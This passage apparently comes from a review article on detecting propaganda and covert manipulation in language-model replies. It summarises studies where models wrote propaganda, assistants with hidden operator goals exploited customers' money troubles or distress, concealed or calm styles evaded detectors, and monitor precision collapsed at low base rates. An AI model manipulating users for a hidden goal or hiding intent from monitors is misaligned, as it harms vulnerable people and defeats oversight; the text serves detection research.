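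The test was easy because one prompt asked for passion and the other forbade it. A simple count of emotional words might have separated the two sets of articles almost as well, but Jose and colleagues don't report such a baseline. The annotators read only Llama's articles, so the figures for GPT-4o and Mistral depend on the detector alone. GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to write the propaganda.

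### Errors in finding techniques

The annotators also marked techniques in the 200 articles. The table gives weighted kappa for the number of times each technique occurs in an article and lists the errors that Jose and colleagues found when they read the detector's flags.

| Technique | People with each other | Detector with people | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.66 to 0.77 | 0.70 to 0.75 | Flags vivid but harmless wording, such as sugar prices "languishing" |
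| Name calling | 0.62 to 0.63 | 0.45 to 0.52 | Flags a quoted insult, such as fans calling a goalkeeper "useless" |
| Appeal to fear | 0.77 to 0.78 | 0.45 to 0.52 | Flags a factual report that people expect a major earthquake |
| Flag-waving | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.49 | Flags "our state" in a message of sympathy after an earthquake |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.60 | Can't tell a true superlative from an exaggerated one |
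| Doubt | 0.30 to 0.46 | 0.03 to 0.37 | Flags mainly questions |

The researchers dropped the "doubt" technique from the rest of the study because the detector agreed so poorly with people on it. Loaded language is the only technique on which the detector clearly agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. The gap is widest for appeal to fear, where people agreed well with each other but not with the detector. More training for annotators wouldn't close that gap, because the detector flags frightening words whether or not the writer uses them to persuade.

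The same errors would be common in a chat, for example when an assistant warns against mixing bleach with ammonia. They can occur even with a strict threshold, since the detector flagged a sentence only if it gave the technique a probability of at least 0.90.

### How the models' propaganda differed from people's

Jose and colleagues used the detector to compare the models' propaganda with articles by people.

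| Technique | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | More than people | More | More |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | More | More | More |
| Flag-waving | 3 times as much | More | More |
| Appeal to fear | 4 times as much | No clear difference | Twice as much |
| Name calling | No clear difference | A third as much | About half as much |

The prompt required urgency and bold claims, which probably explains part of this profile. Detector errors may explain some of the flag-waving. In their neutral articles, Llama and Mistral also had more detected flag-waving than people did, which would happen if the detector reacted to phrases such as "our community" and the models used them more often.

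The human check also gives little support to the exact ratios, because it treated all counts of four or more as equal. An article with 4 appeals to fear would have looked the same as one with 16. The finding that models rely more on emotional language and less on insults is better supported than any exact ratio, but it describes propaganda that models were asked to write. *Spontaneous Persuasion* examined ordinary chatbot advice and found mostly logical appeals.

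### Training a model to avoid propaganda

When a system prompt told GPT-4o to be factual and not to produce propaganda, the detector still classed 99% of its articles as propaganda. Jose and colleagues therefore changed Llama's weights, using pairs of articles about the same claim, one propagandistic and one neutral. They compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the neutral articles. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer the neutral article in each pair. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does both at once. They then asked each version to write propaganda on each of 250 new claims.

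| Version of Llama 3.1 | Classed as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

The ORPO version used about as few techniques as the original Llama did in its neutral articles. But a model trained away from flagged wording may have become less manipulative or only harder to detect. The training makes the second possibility more likely in one respect, because the researchers used their own detector both to sort the news articles into propaganda and non-propaganda before building the pairs and to judge the result. Llama was therefore partly learning to avoid being flagged by that detector.

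In a blind check of 50 articles by the ORPO version of Llama, one annotator classed 49 as non-propaganda and the other classed all 50 that way. This shows that the change did not come only from wording that the detector missed, because the annotators would have recognised more of the articles as propaganda if it had.

However, the annotators could judge only the text of the articles. The prompt had also told Llama to select facts for one side, and an article can do that in calm language. Nobody checked which facts the articles left out or measured what readers believed afterwards. Jose and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that did measure readers' beliefs, in which 43.5% of people who read propaganda by GPT-3 agreed with its claim, compared with 24.4% of a control group. Repeating it with articles by the original Llama and the ORPO version would show whether training the model to avoid the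 techniques also made its articles less persuasive.

### Overt and subtle persuasion

*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of machine-written text than obvious propaganda alone. Its dataset, Persuaficial, has about 65,000 machine-written texts in six languages. To produce them, four models paraphrased persuasive texts by people, rewrote those texts to be more subtle or more forceful, and wrote freely from a neutral one-sentence summary.

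The detectors in this study were models prompted to answer yes or no when asked whether a text contained persuasion. They weren't trained on news labels and didn't name techniques. Each test combined 500 persuasive texts with 500 non-persuasive texts written by people. Because the non-persuasive texts were the same in every test, any change in a detector's F1 came from how many persuasive texts it caught.

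Modzelewski and colleagues report only F1, but we can work out the share caught and the share of false alarms. On the freely written texts, each detector's F1 was almost always the same whichever model wrote them, as it would be if the detector caught all 500. From that, we can calculate its number of false alarms and then the other shares. The table shows the results for English news.

| Detector | False alarms | Caught: written by people | Caught: paraphrased | Caught: subtler | Caught: more forceful | Caught: freely written |
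|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23% | 72% | 66% | 31% | 85% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 77% | 73% | 38% | 88% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 81% | 82% | 64% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 89% | 89% | 71% | 97% | 100% |

When models wrote freely or forcefully, their persuasion was easier to detect than people's. The news-trained detector's 99% on GPT-4o and Mistral fits this pattern, since those articles were also overt. Subtle persuasion was much harder to detect. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 31% of the subtle texts and 23% of the texts without persuasion, so its flags were very weak evidence of subtle persuasion. Gemini caught far more of the subtle texts, but partly because it flagged a large share of all texts.

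On subtle texts, F1 fell by an average of 20% across the three English sources and by 28% on news alone. The average drop is smaller because it includes a Reddit debating forum, where the detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.67 even on texts by people. Flagging every text would have scored 0.67, so the detectors' scores had little room to fall. The four kinds of text ranked in the same order in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian.

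The subtle texts may also have been less persuasive. Two annotators checked 400 of the English machine-written texts, and almost 98% met the criteria for containing persuasion and following the instructions. But any persuasion counted, even a statement with a justification, so a rewrite could lose most of its force and still pass. The detectors may therefore have missed some texts because those texts were less persuasive, and as with the retrained Llama, only a test on readers could show how many.

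### Paraphrase and technique labels

Paraphrasing at the same strength barely affected the prompted detectors, lowering F1 by less than 1% on average. Trained classifiers may be more fragile because they can depend on particular words, as the flag-waving errors show. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) provides some evidence of this from a related task. A trained BERT model that worked well on human-written fake news did worse after Llama paraphrased the articles. A shift in sentiment may be one reason.

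*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) comes closer to testing technique detection because it uses the SemEval-2020 articles, but it reduces their labels to whether a sentence contains any technique. A classifier could pass this test even if it mistook an appeal to fear for loaded language, so neither study measures how often a classifier still identifies the correct technique after a paraphrase.

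Measuring how many detections a classifier loses when a model paraphrases propaganda would require people to label the paraphrases again. If a model turns "the council's disgraceful budget" into "the council's unpopular budget", the loaded language may be gone. A classifier that leaves the new sentence unmarked could be right, but a test that reused the old label would count this as a miss. The developer should measure the loss only on passages where annotators still find the technique.

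### Labels taken from the request

Machine-written text could also supply examples of rare techniques. Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, had GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 attack 972 press releases from American government agencies and laboratories. For each release, each model used each of the 23 techniques on the European list twice, once in a statement and once in a social media post. This produced 134,136 texts, or 5,832 for each technique, even the ones rare in news.

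The researchers labelled each text with the technique they had requested, so a label can be wrong in the same way as one based on an article's outlet. A model asked for a straw man may instead just criticise the agency in loaded language. Every text in the collection is an attack, so a classifier also needs examples of fair criticism of the same press releases to learn what not to flag.

### Who wrote a text and what it does

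Detecting machine authorship and detecting persuasion are separate tasks, although people sometimes treat machine authorship as a sign of manipulation. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) treated them separately in *Propaganda Forensics*, a study of 2,646 French articles that a pro-Russian campaign published on 84 websites posing as news outlets.

Researchers compared the campaign's articles with articles from mainstream French newspapers. The campaign's articles were vaguer, more subjective and more negative, and only 11% of their sentences contained quotations, compared with 32% in the newspapers. To establish who wrote the campaign's articles, the researchers looked for traces of a language model. On 50 of the campaign's websites, at least one article contained leftover text such as a model's comments on its instructions. One article included a model's checklist of the instructions it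 had followed, which were to condemn President Macron, praise Putin and remove references to other media.

The checklist is strong evidence of that article's authorship and intent. But only about 9% of the articles had any leftovers, and the language model that found them may have made mistakes. Icard and colleagues also point out that the two sets of articles differ in authorship, purpose and outlet. The vagueness could therefore come from the propagandist's instructions, the model's style or both. A person following the same checklist would have attacked Macron just as much.

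Persuaficial shows that results on the two tasks move in opposite directions. Modzelewski and colleagues trained simple classifiers on grammar and vocabulary to distinguish GPT-4.1 Mini's persuasive texts from those written by people. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the best classifier's accuracy and the average change in F1 for detecting persuasion in English.

| Kind of machine-written text | Accuracy in recognising machine authorship | Change in F1 for detecting persuasion |
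|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | 76% | −1% |
| Subtler | 87% | −20% |
| More forceful | 85% | +5% |
| Freely written | 98% | +10% |

Making the persuasion subtler made it harder to detect, but the subtler texts were easier to recognise as machine-written than the paraphrases were. Detecting machine authorship wouldn't help flag manipulation by an assistant, because a model writes all of the assistant's replies, manipulative or not.

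A persuasion detector can also learn to detect machine writing instead of persuasion during training. In Persuaficial's tests, all the machine-written texts are persuasive, and people wrote all the non-persuasive ones. The prompted models weren't trained on these texts, so they couldn't learn this pattern from them. A classifier trained on the same mix could learn machine style, just as classifiers trained on outlet labels learned house style, and flag almost everything an assistant writes. Adding machine paraphrases of the non-persuasive texts to the training and test data would help prevent this. Jose and colleagues' test avoided the problem because a model wrote both the propaganda and the neutral articles.

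## Building and testing detectors for assistant replies

Jose, Modzelewski and their colleagues tested machine-written propaganda that imitated articles and posts for a general audience. An assistant's reply resembles news even less, and the difference affects which labels make sense and which texts a developer has to collect.

News writers often appeal to groups, as in "our nation" or "every family in this town", and techniques such as flag-waving depend on these appeals. An assistant addresses one person as "you" and can use what that person has just said. "You mentioned that cash is short" contains no charged words, and whether it pressures the user depends on the earlier message and on what the assistant recommends next. A sentence that urges the reader to act stands out in a news report, but assistants are normally expected to give advice, as when a user asks which insurance to buy.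 Tone is little help in detecting manipulation, because a model can recommend the worse option as calmly as the better one.

The goal behind an assistant's replies is also harder to see than a newspaper's politics. A regular reader can work out the politics by comparing articles, but the business that deploys an assistant (the operator) writes its goal into a system prompt that the customer never sees.

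Because more news articles can't make up for this domain shift, a developer needs assistant replies, the messages they answer, and a reliable way to tell which replies serve a hidden goal. Jiang and colleagues built a dataset with all three. In one example of how they did it, an airline customer who is short of money has to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund.

### Replies with a known goal

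The dataset starts from 540 scenarios about everyday decisions, 45 in each of 12 domains such as health, housing and travel. Each scenario has a fictional company, a customer, a question and two options. Before giving a model any goal, the researchers asked it 20 times which option it would choose. They kept the scenario for that model only if it clearly picked an option in at least 12 answers and picked the same one in at least 80% of those.

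In the airline scenario, the model initially recommended the refund all 20 times, so the voucher became the operator's goal. Given that consistency, a rise in voucher recommendations must come from the goal and not from the model switching between two similar options.

Each customer message contains one sentence about the customer's situation. Every vulnerable sentence has a matched control that states the opposite.

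| Situation | Vulnerable message | Control message |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | "I feel very anxious about this and cannot think straight." | The customer is calm and in no hurry |
| Money | "Money is extremely tight for me right now." | The customer has no money worries |
| Knowledge | "I don't really understand how these things work." | The customer knows the subject fairly well |
| Support | "I have nobody in my life to talk this through with." | The customer can ask family and friends |

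The system prompt came in five versions. One gave the assistant no goal. The overt version told it to get the customer to choose the goal option, and the other three added to that instruction. The covert version told the assistant to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser. The policy version called the goal company policy. The incentive version promised 100 points for success and told the assistant to consider what the customer believes, wants and fears.

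Fifteen models each wrote two replies for every combination, which makes 80 replies per model for each scenario. The 7,745 pairs of model and scenario that passed the first check produced 619,600 replies.

The matched controls make it possible to measure whether an assistant targets vulnerable customers or treats everyone the same way:

targeting = (rise in exploitation when the goal is added, vulnerable message) − (the same rise, control message)

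Suppose adding the goal raises the share of replies that exploit the customer's situation from 2% to 20% when money is tight, and from 1% to 9% when it isn't. The increases are 18 and 8 percentage points, so targeting is the difference between them, 10 percentage points.

The nine open models pushed the goal option in 13.9% of replies when given no goal and in 54.1% when given the overt goal. Under the overt goal, targeting was 10.4 points for money trouble and 6.7 points for distress. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction.

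For low knowledge, targeting was −3.4 points, so assistants made more use of the control message than of the low-knowledge message. The control message is not neutral, because customers who say they know how things work may be easy to flatter into skipping an inspection or a second opinion. An assistant that exploited every customer equally would have a targeting score of zero, but testing a third kind of message, with no personal sentence, would reveal the exploitation.

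### Three questions about one reply

Jiang and colleagues give each reply two yes-or-no labels. A reply is a push if it steers the customer towards the operator's option. A reply is exploitative if any sentence uses what the customer disclosed to argue or press for that option, for deciding immediately, or for not consulting anyone else. Sympathy alone doesn't count as exploitative. The table applies these definitions to four invented replies to the airline customer.

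| Reply | Push | Exploitative |
|---|---|---|
| "Take the refund. It's worth more, and you can spend it on anything." | No | No |
| "I'd take the voucher. You can use it on any of our routes." | Yes | No |
| "I'm sorry money is so tight. I'd take the voucher, which is valid for a year." | Yes | No |
| "With money so tight, take the voucher now so you have something in hand." | Yes | Yes |

These labels define three tasks for a detector. The first is to find exploitative pushes among all replies, so it should flag only the last reply in the table. The second is to separate exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk, which leaves out the reply that recommends the refund. The third, attribution, is to decide whether a push comes from an operator's goal or from the model itself. An auditor needs to know this before blaming the operator, since the models sometimes pushed the worse option unprompted.

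The detector receives only the reply, or the reply and the customer's message, without the system prompt or the model's original preference. The goal helps to produce the labels, but an outside auditor wouldn't have it.

Other researchers have used more information from the assistant's side. Shen and colleagues offered their chatbot three randomly drawn tactics at each turn, and it chose one or none. A developer could use a record of these choices as labels without paying annotators, but the labels would show which tactic the model planned to use, and the reply might not use it. Yue and colleagues let their judge read the model's private reasoning, so a detector trained on the judge's scores would have to predict things that may not be evident in the conversation.

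Human annotators should therefore check labels against the visible text. For *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had models write conversations in which a chatbot was told to use a named tactic, such as guilt-tripping. Annotators saw manipulation in 84% of these conversations, so labels copied from the instructions would have been wrong for about one in six. They also saw it in 75% of conversations where the chatbot was told only to be persuasive, and in 10% where it was told to be helpful.

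### Agreement on a narrow question

Two language models labelled all the replies in the airline dataset. To check the labels, two people labelled 300 replies without knowing which model wrote each reply or what kind of instruction it was given. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the models and Cohen's kappa for the other two rows.

| Who agrees | Push | Exploitative |
|---|---|---|
| The two labelling models, all replies | 0.85 | 0.60 |
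| The two people, 300 replies | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| The models' shared label with the people's shared label | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The bottom row covers only the 252 replies on which the two people agreed, so it leaves out the hardest cases. Even the 0.69 may be too high, because 200 of the 300 replies came from the detectors' test sets, which include only replies that both models labelled the same way.

The people still agreed much better than annotators usually do when labelling techniques in news, but chatbot text isn't easier to label in general. Two researchers on Smith and colleagues' team labelled 100 chatbot replies using a list of 17 tactics and five hidden incentives. Their kappa was between 0.35 and 0.49, and a prompted model's kappa with them was at most 0.11. In Contro and colleagues' study, alpha was 0.61 for whether a conversation was manipulative at all, but for individual tactics it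 ranged from 0.17 for negging (undermining someone's confidence with backhanded remarks) to 0.59 for peer pressure.

The more likely reason is that annotators answer a narrower question. An annotator of the airline reply checks whether it uses one known sentence to support one known option, instead of choosing among 17 or 23 labels. Knowing the goal probably explains most of the high agreement on pushes, since nobody has to guess what the writer wants. The matched controls matter less for agreement than for the test, because they stop a detector from treating any mention of money as exploitation. Nobody has measured these effects separately. New annotators could label the same replies without being told the goal, which would show how much knowing it contributes.

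### Separating exploitation from sales talk

Jiang and colleagues trained their detectors on replies by the nine open models under the overt goal and tested them on new scenarios, all four kinds of goal and six closed commercial models. They balanced every set to have equal numbers of exploitative and harmless pushes for each combination of scenario, situation, model and message type, so guessing is right half the time. The table gives average accuracy on the second task.

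| Detector | Reply alone | Reply and message |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts (logistic regression) | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.5% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 83.0% |

Counting words works far better on the other two tasks, with an AUROC of 83% to 87%, compared with 67% to 70% here. A push has typical wording, but an exploitative push and an honest one can share most of their words.

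Including the user's message helps the transformers and slightly hurts logistic regression. Because the sets are balanced, the message is useful only in combination with the reply. A transformer can relate "money is extremely tight" in the message to "you'd have something in hand" in the reply. Logistic regression weighs each word separately, so the message only adds words that it can't relate to the reply.

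Prompted models averaged at most 62%. This is weaker evidence against prompting than it seems, because prompted models also produced the gold labels, and those labels agreed well with human labels. The labelling models were given the operator's goal and examined the reply sentence by sentence, while the tested models answered a single question about the whole reply. The fine-tuned detectors could also learn the labelling models' patterns from thousands of examples.

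The tested models had no worked examples in their prompts either, and a related task suggests that a few could help a lot. For *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025) generated 630 conversations and sorted them by whether the chatbot recommended a product on request, recommended one unasked or made no recommendation. GPT-4 classified 65.4% of conversations correctly when its prompt contained only definitions, and 86.4% with one example of each class. A small trained model reached 78.6%. The conversations all came from similar prompts, so examples may help less on real chats.

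Detectors also miss exploitative replies more often when customers are short of money, which is where mistakes matter most, and the 83% average obscures this. Replies to control messages can be labelled exploitative too, for instance when they say that someone with plenty of money might as well buy the more expensive option, but detectors find these much more easily. When DeBERTa read replies by the open models together with the customer's message, it missed 10.4% of the exploitative replies to customers who said money wasn't an issue, but 28.6% of those to customers who said it was tight. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because replies to people in difficulty often mention the difficulty to express sympathy, which makes sympathy hard to distinguish from pressure. They recommend a lower threshold for flagging replies to such customers, or human review.

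These accuracies also don't cover ambiguous cases, because the researchers discarded replies on which the two labelling models disagreed. A detector in real use would have to classify those replies too, and far fewer than half of the attempts to persuade might be exploitative.

### The same reply to a different customer

Whether a reply is exploitative can depend on the customer's circumstances. In one of the dataset's examples, an assistant secretly trying to sell a $3,000 laser treatment package compares costs in a balanced tone, then offers a payment plan that locks in today's price. Both labelling models marked the offer as exploitative because the customer had said that money was extremely tight. The same offer would just describe a way to pay if the customer had plenty of money.

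To test this systematically, Jiang and colleagues took pushing replies, replaced the personal sentence in the customer's message with its opposite, and had the two models label the new pair of message and reply. Many replies were exploitative with one message but not with the other. DeBERTa scored as follows on those replies.

| What the detector reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reply alone | 50.0% |
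| Message alone | 59.1% |
| Both | 96.1% |

A detector that sees only the reply has to score 50%, because every reply appears once with each label. Adding the customer's message gained only 3 or 4 points earlier because, in ordinary data, the assistant often repeats the customer's situation ("since money is tight"), so the reply already contains much of what the customer wrote.

The swaps created some odd conversations. If a customer says money is no problem and the assistant answers "since money is so tight", the reply reads like a mistake, and a detector could score well just by checking whether the two texts describe the same situation. The labelling models rated only 14.3% of the swapped pairs as natural. Accuracy on those pairs was still 93.7%, so mismatches don't explain the whole result. The result would be more convincing if people had written replies that suited both customers.

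A detector should therefore store and read the customer's message along with the reply. A detector that is given only the assistant's messages, perhaps to protect privacy, can't distinguish these cases however good its model is.

### New models, new customers and new wording

A deployed detector will be applied to models, customers and phrasings that were absent from its training data. The table shows AUROC on the second task for the open models. Each row compares a test with distribution shift to a matching test without it.

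| What changes in the test | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 12 domains is new | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| The family of models is new | 68.7% | 67.3% |
| The vulnerability is new | 84.0% | 73.0% |
| Customers describe their situation in new words | 88.4% | 82.2% |
| The assistant must not repeat personal details | 88.4% | 89.1% |
| Another model has paraphrased the reply | 86.7% | 85.4% |
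| Paraphrased, with telltale phrases banned | 86.7% | 83.5% |

The small loss on a new family of models is little evidence that a detector works on models it wasn't trained on, because the comparison detector was already weak and had little room to get worse. The results on commercial models are better evidence. DeBERTa wasn't trained on any replies from GPT or Gemini models, but its accuracy on them was still 85.3% and 84.7% when it was also given the message. A platform could therefore train a detector on replies from open models that it runs itself, then use it on replies from other models.

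The baselines differ mainly because the detectors had different amounts of training data. With 824 replies, AUROC was between 60% and 66%. It was about 69% with 1,200 to 1,500 replies, 84% with around 3,000 and 89% with nearly 5,000. Šuppa and Kopčan got good results from 500 examples on many text classification tasks, but a developer who trained a detector on only 500 replies here would probably conclude, wrongly, that exploitation can't be detected.

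Detection scores drop 11 points when the customer's vulnerability is missing from the training data, perhaps because assistants exploit each vulnerability with a different argument. They usually promised relief to customers in distress, as when one told an anxious customer with a head injury to sleep it off at home instead of going to hospital. They presented costs as savings to people short of money, and told people with nobody to ask that they could rely on the assistant. A detector trained on three of these arguments may not recognise the fourth. Real customers also disclose illness, bereavement, old age or an approaching deadline, which are not among the four situations, so the lower score may be more realistic.

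Paraphrasing the replies lowered the detector's score by only 1.3 points, or 3.2 points when the researchers banned phrases such as "given your" and "you mentioned". The detector therefore doesn't depend on a handful of expressions. But Jiang and colleagues don't report relabelling the paraphrases, so some of the drop may come from replies that were no longer exploitative after paraphrasing.

Deliberate changes of style can weaken detectors more, as Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*. They trained detectors on one collection of advertisements hidden in the answers of AI search tools, then had models rewrite the advertisements in four styles while keeping the product, the question and the rest of the answer the same. The table gives recall for the style that was hardest to detect, which uses rational arguments and conceals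 the promotional intent.

| Detector | Advertisements like those in training | Concealed and rational, familiar models | Concealed and rational, new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (word counts) | 0.914 | 0.461 | 0.430 |
| MiniLM, reading pairs of sentences | 0.938 | 0.709 | 0.627 |
| ModernBERT, reading pairs of sentences | 0.977 | 0.855 | 0.808 |
| ModernBERT, labelling each word | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.989 |

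In 20 of 28 comparisons, the detectors found emotional advertisements significantly more easily than rational ones. This gives advertisers a reason to write calmly if they want to avoid detection. Calm writing would also be harder to catch with a detector trained on emotive news language.

The detector that labels each word lost almost no recall. It learned to mark the product, the advertiser and the rest of the advertisement, and every advertisement had to name its product whatever its style. But a second model inserted the advertisements, while the answers without them had no insertions, so the detector may partly be recognising added sentences. Having the same models insert harmless sentences into the other answers would control for this.

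A detector can miss harmful replies in a setting if its training data contains only harmless examples from that setting. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of hidden intentions in model output, classifiers were very accurate in the setting they had trained on but less accurate on normal replies from a second setting. Adding normal replies from the second setting to the training data solved this problem, but performance collapsed when the hidden intention appeared there too, for example as needless censorship of questions about plants. The classifiers had probably learned that everything in the second setting was harmless. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by including both exploitative and harmless pushes for every scenario and model.

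### Tracing a push to a hidden goal

The detectors fail most clearly at attribution. The table gives AUROC for detectors trained only on overt goals and given only the reply.

| Operator's instruction in the test | Open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Overt goal | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| Goal described as company policy | 95.9% | 93.5% |
| Points for success | 98.4% | 94.8% |
| Hidden goal, written like a neutral adviser | 61.2% | 53.3% |

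On 50 pushes from the covert test, the two human annotators did little better than the detector. They were right about 56% and 66% of the time, and the detector was right about 58% of the time. Exploitation was still detectable in covert replies, with an AUROC of about 90%. An auditor can therefore show that a reply used a customer's money trouble against them, but not that the operator asked for it.

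The result also depends on how the assistant hides the goal. AUROC was 88.3% when the assistant was told to write like a caring friend, but only 48.0% when it was told to give only plain facts.

Training on a mix of all four kinds of goal, with no more data than before, raised AUROC on covert replies by commercial models from 53.3% to 84.3%. A detector trained only on covert replies reached 95.5% on new covert replies from the open models.

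These improved detectors may, however, be separating the replies by writing style. The assistants that wrote the covert replies were instructed to sound neutral, while those that pushed without a goal were not. One sign of this problem is that the detector trained on covert replies reached only 57.9% on overt ones, where the goal should be easiest to see. Such a detector might wrongly flag an honest operator who had only asked for balanced answers. To rule out style as the explanation, a developer would need a further control, an assistant with the neutral-adviser instruction but no goal.

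Given these results, a detector's score would be a poor basis for holding an operator responsible. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals, which an auditor could then look up.

### What the controlled design leaves out

The features that make these labels reliable also make the conversations less realistic. Each conversation is in English and has one message and one reply about two options. Real customers often compare several products and reveal their circumstances gradually and indirectly. "They cut my hours last month" suggests much the same thing as "money is extremely tight", but a detector has to infer the shortage of money. The 6.2-point loss on new wordings came from sentences that still stated the situation outright, so the loss could be larger with indirect hints.

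In the dataset, the operator's goal also always opposes the model's own recommendation, but in practice the two often coincide. A shop may want to sell a repair plan to a customer who couldn't afford a repair and would be right to buy it. "Since money is tight, the plan would protect you from a large bill" meets the definition of exploitation, yet it may be good advice. Because the dataset has no such cases, nobody knows how often the detectors would flag this kind of advice. The model's recommendation also isn't necessarily the better option for the customer. A developer could add scenarios in which independent experts favour the operator's option, and measure how many honest replies the detector flags.

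Detectors also need testing in longer conversations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) used a prompted open model to detect five kinds of dark pattern while people chatted, and a companion beside the conversation displayed warnings. Each participant saw 28 replies, some of which were scripted to contain a dark pattern. The classifier's labels differed from the script on an average of 5.69 replies per person, which is about 80% agreement, and false alarms were more common than misses. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, because a chatbot can produce a dark pattern that the script didn't call for. If most were wrong, a typical participant received around three false warnings in one sitting.

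## Setting thresholds and interpreting flags

Suppose a shop's chatbot sends 10,000 replies and 1% of them are manipulative. A detector catches 80% of the manipulative replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags (14%) are correct. On a balanced test set, with as many manipulative replies as harmless ones, 94% of the same detector's flags would be correct. If 9.1% of replies were manipulative, about 62% of its flags would be correct.

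In the customer-chat study by Jiang and colleagues, 9.1% of the open models' replies with either no goal or an overt one were exploitative pushes. On these replies, the detectors that read the customer's message had an area under the precision-recall curve (roughly the average precision across all levels of recall) of 67% to 69%, compared with 9.1% for random scores. With the threshold tuned for F1, the better detector had a recall of 67% and a precision of 65%, so about a third of its flags were wrong, even though its AUROC was 94%.

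Those figures imply a false-alarm rate (the share of non-exploitative replies that the detector flags) of about 3.6%. If recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same but only 1% of replies were exploitative, 16% of the flags would be correct.

Serious problems may be rarer still in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real assistant conversations, found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. Manipulation is a different problem, but if it were equally rare, only about 1 in 80 of the example detector's flags would be right. Rates also vary by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment. A developer therefore has to measure the base rate in the kind of conversations the detector will check.

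### Estimating how common a tactic is

Flags that are mostly wrong can still show how common a tactic is, if the developer knows how often the detector errs. The flagged replies are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

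In the example, this gives (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.0075 / 0.75 = 1%, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that label text.

The estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. Suppose the detector runs on new text, where it wrongly flags 6% of harmless replies instead of 5%. It raises 674 flags, and a developer who still assumes 5% gets an estimate of 2.3%. The estimate has more than doubled, even though the amount of manipulation hasn't changed. If the false-alarm rate fell to 4%, the estimate would be −0.3%, which is impossible.

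Low recall makes this worse because the correction then divides by a small number. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes the result unstable. With a recall of 20%, the same one-point error in the false-alarm rate would shift the estimate by 6.6 points instead of 1.3.

Manipulation may be present even when the flag rate is zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of assistants that handle transactions, a language model with a recall of about 20% reported no defects in one test. The paper concludes that such a result puts no upper limit on the true defect rate unless people also label some of the conversations.

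*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, warns that the corrected count is meaningless when only about one report in a thousand is a true case, unless there are almost no false alarms. It applied the correction only to reports that an earlier stage had selected, 78% of which were true cases. An auditor could similarly start with conversations in which a customer asks to cancel, but the estimate would then cover only those conversations.

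Human labels are often more useful for counting cases directly than for correcting the detector's count. Suppose the developer can pay people to label 2,000 of the 10,000 replies.

| How the developer uses 2,000 labels | Approximate 95% margin around 1% |
|---|---|
| Measure the false-alarm rate on a random sample, then apply the correction | ±1.3 points |
| Count the manipulative replies in a random sample and ignore the detector | ±0.4 points |
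| Label all 575 flagged replies and a random 1,425 of the others | ±0.2 points |

With the last method, people would typically find 80 manipulative replies among the flagged ones and 3 in the sample of unflagged ones. Each reply in that sample represents 6.6 unflagged replies, so the 3 represent about 20, and the estimated total is about 100. The detector makes the estimate more precise by directing people to the likely cases, and its errors don't bias the result.

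*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. It samples content with high risk scores more often, then weights each item to correct for the uneven sampling. A language model labels the sample, and its false alarms still distort the estimate. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the measured violations are false. They treat a sudden rise as suspect until experts have checked the items that contribute most to it.

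### Four uses for flags

Ranking replies for human review tolerates the most errors. In the example, one in seven flagged replies is manipulative, compared with one in a hundred replies overall. Reviewers can start with the highest scores and stop when they run out of time. They also need to read some unflagged replies to learn which tactics the detector misses.

To monitor manipulation over time, a developer needs stable error rates more than low ones. If the flagged share rises from 5.75% to 6.5% and the error rates haven't changed, manipulation has risen by one percentage point. But a new version of the assistant that expresses more sympathy could raise the flagged share by the same amount by triggering more false alarms.

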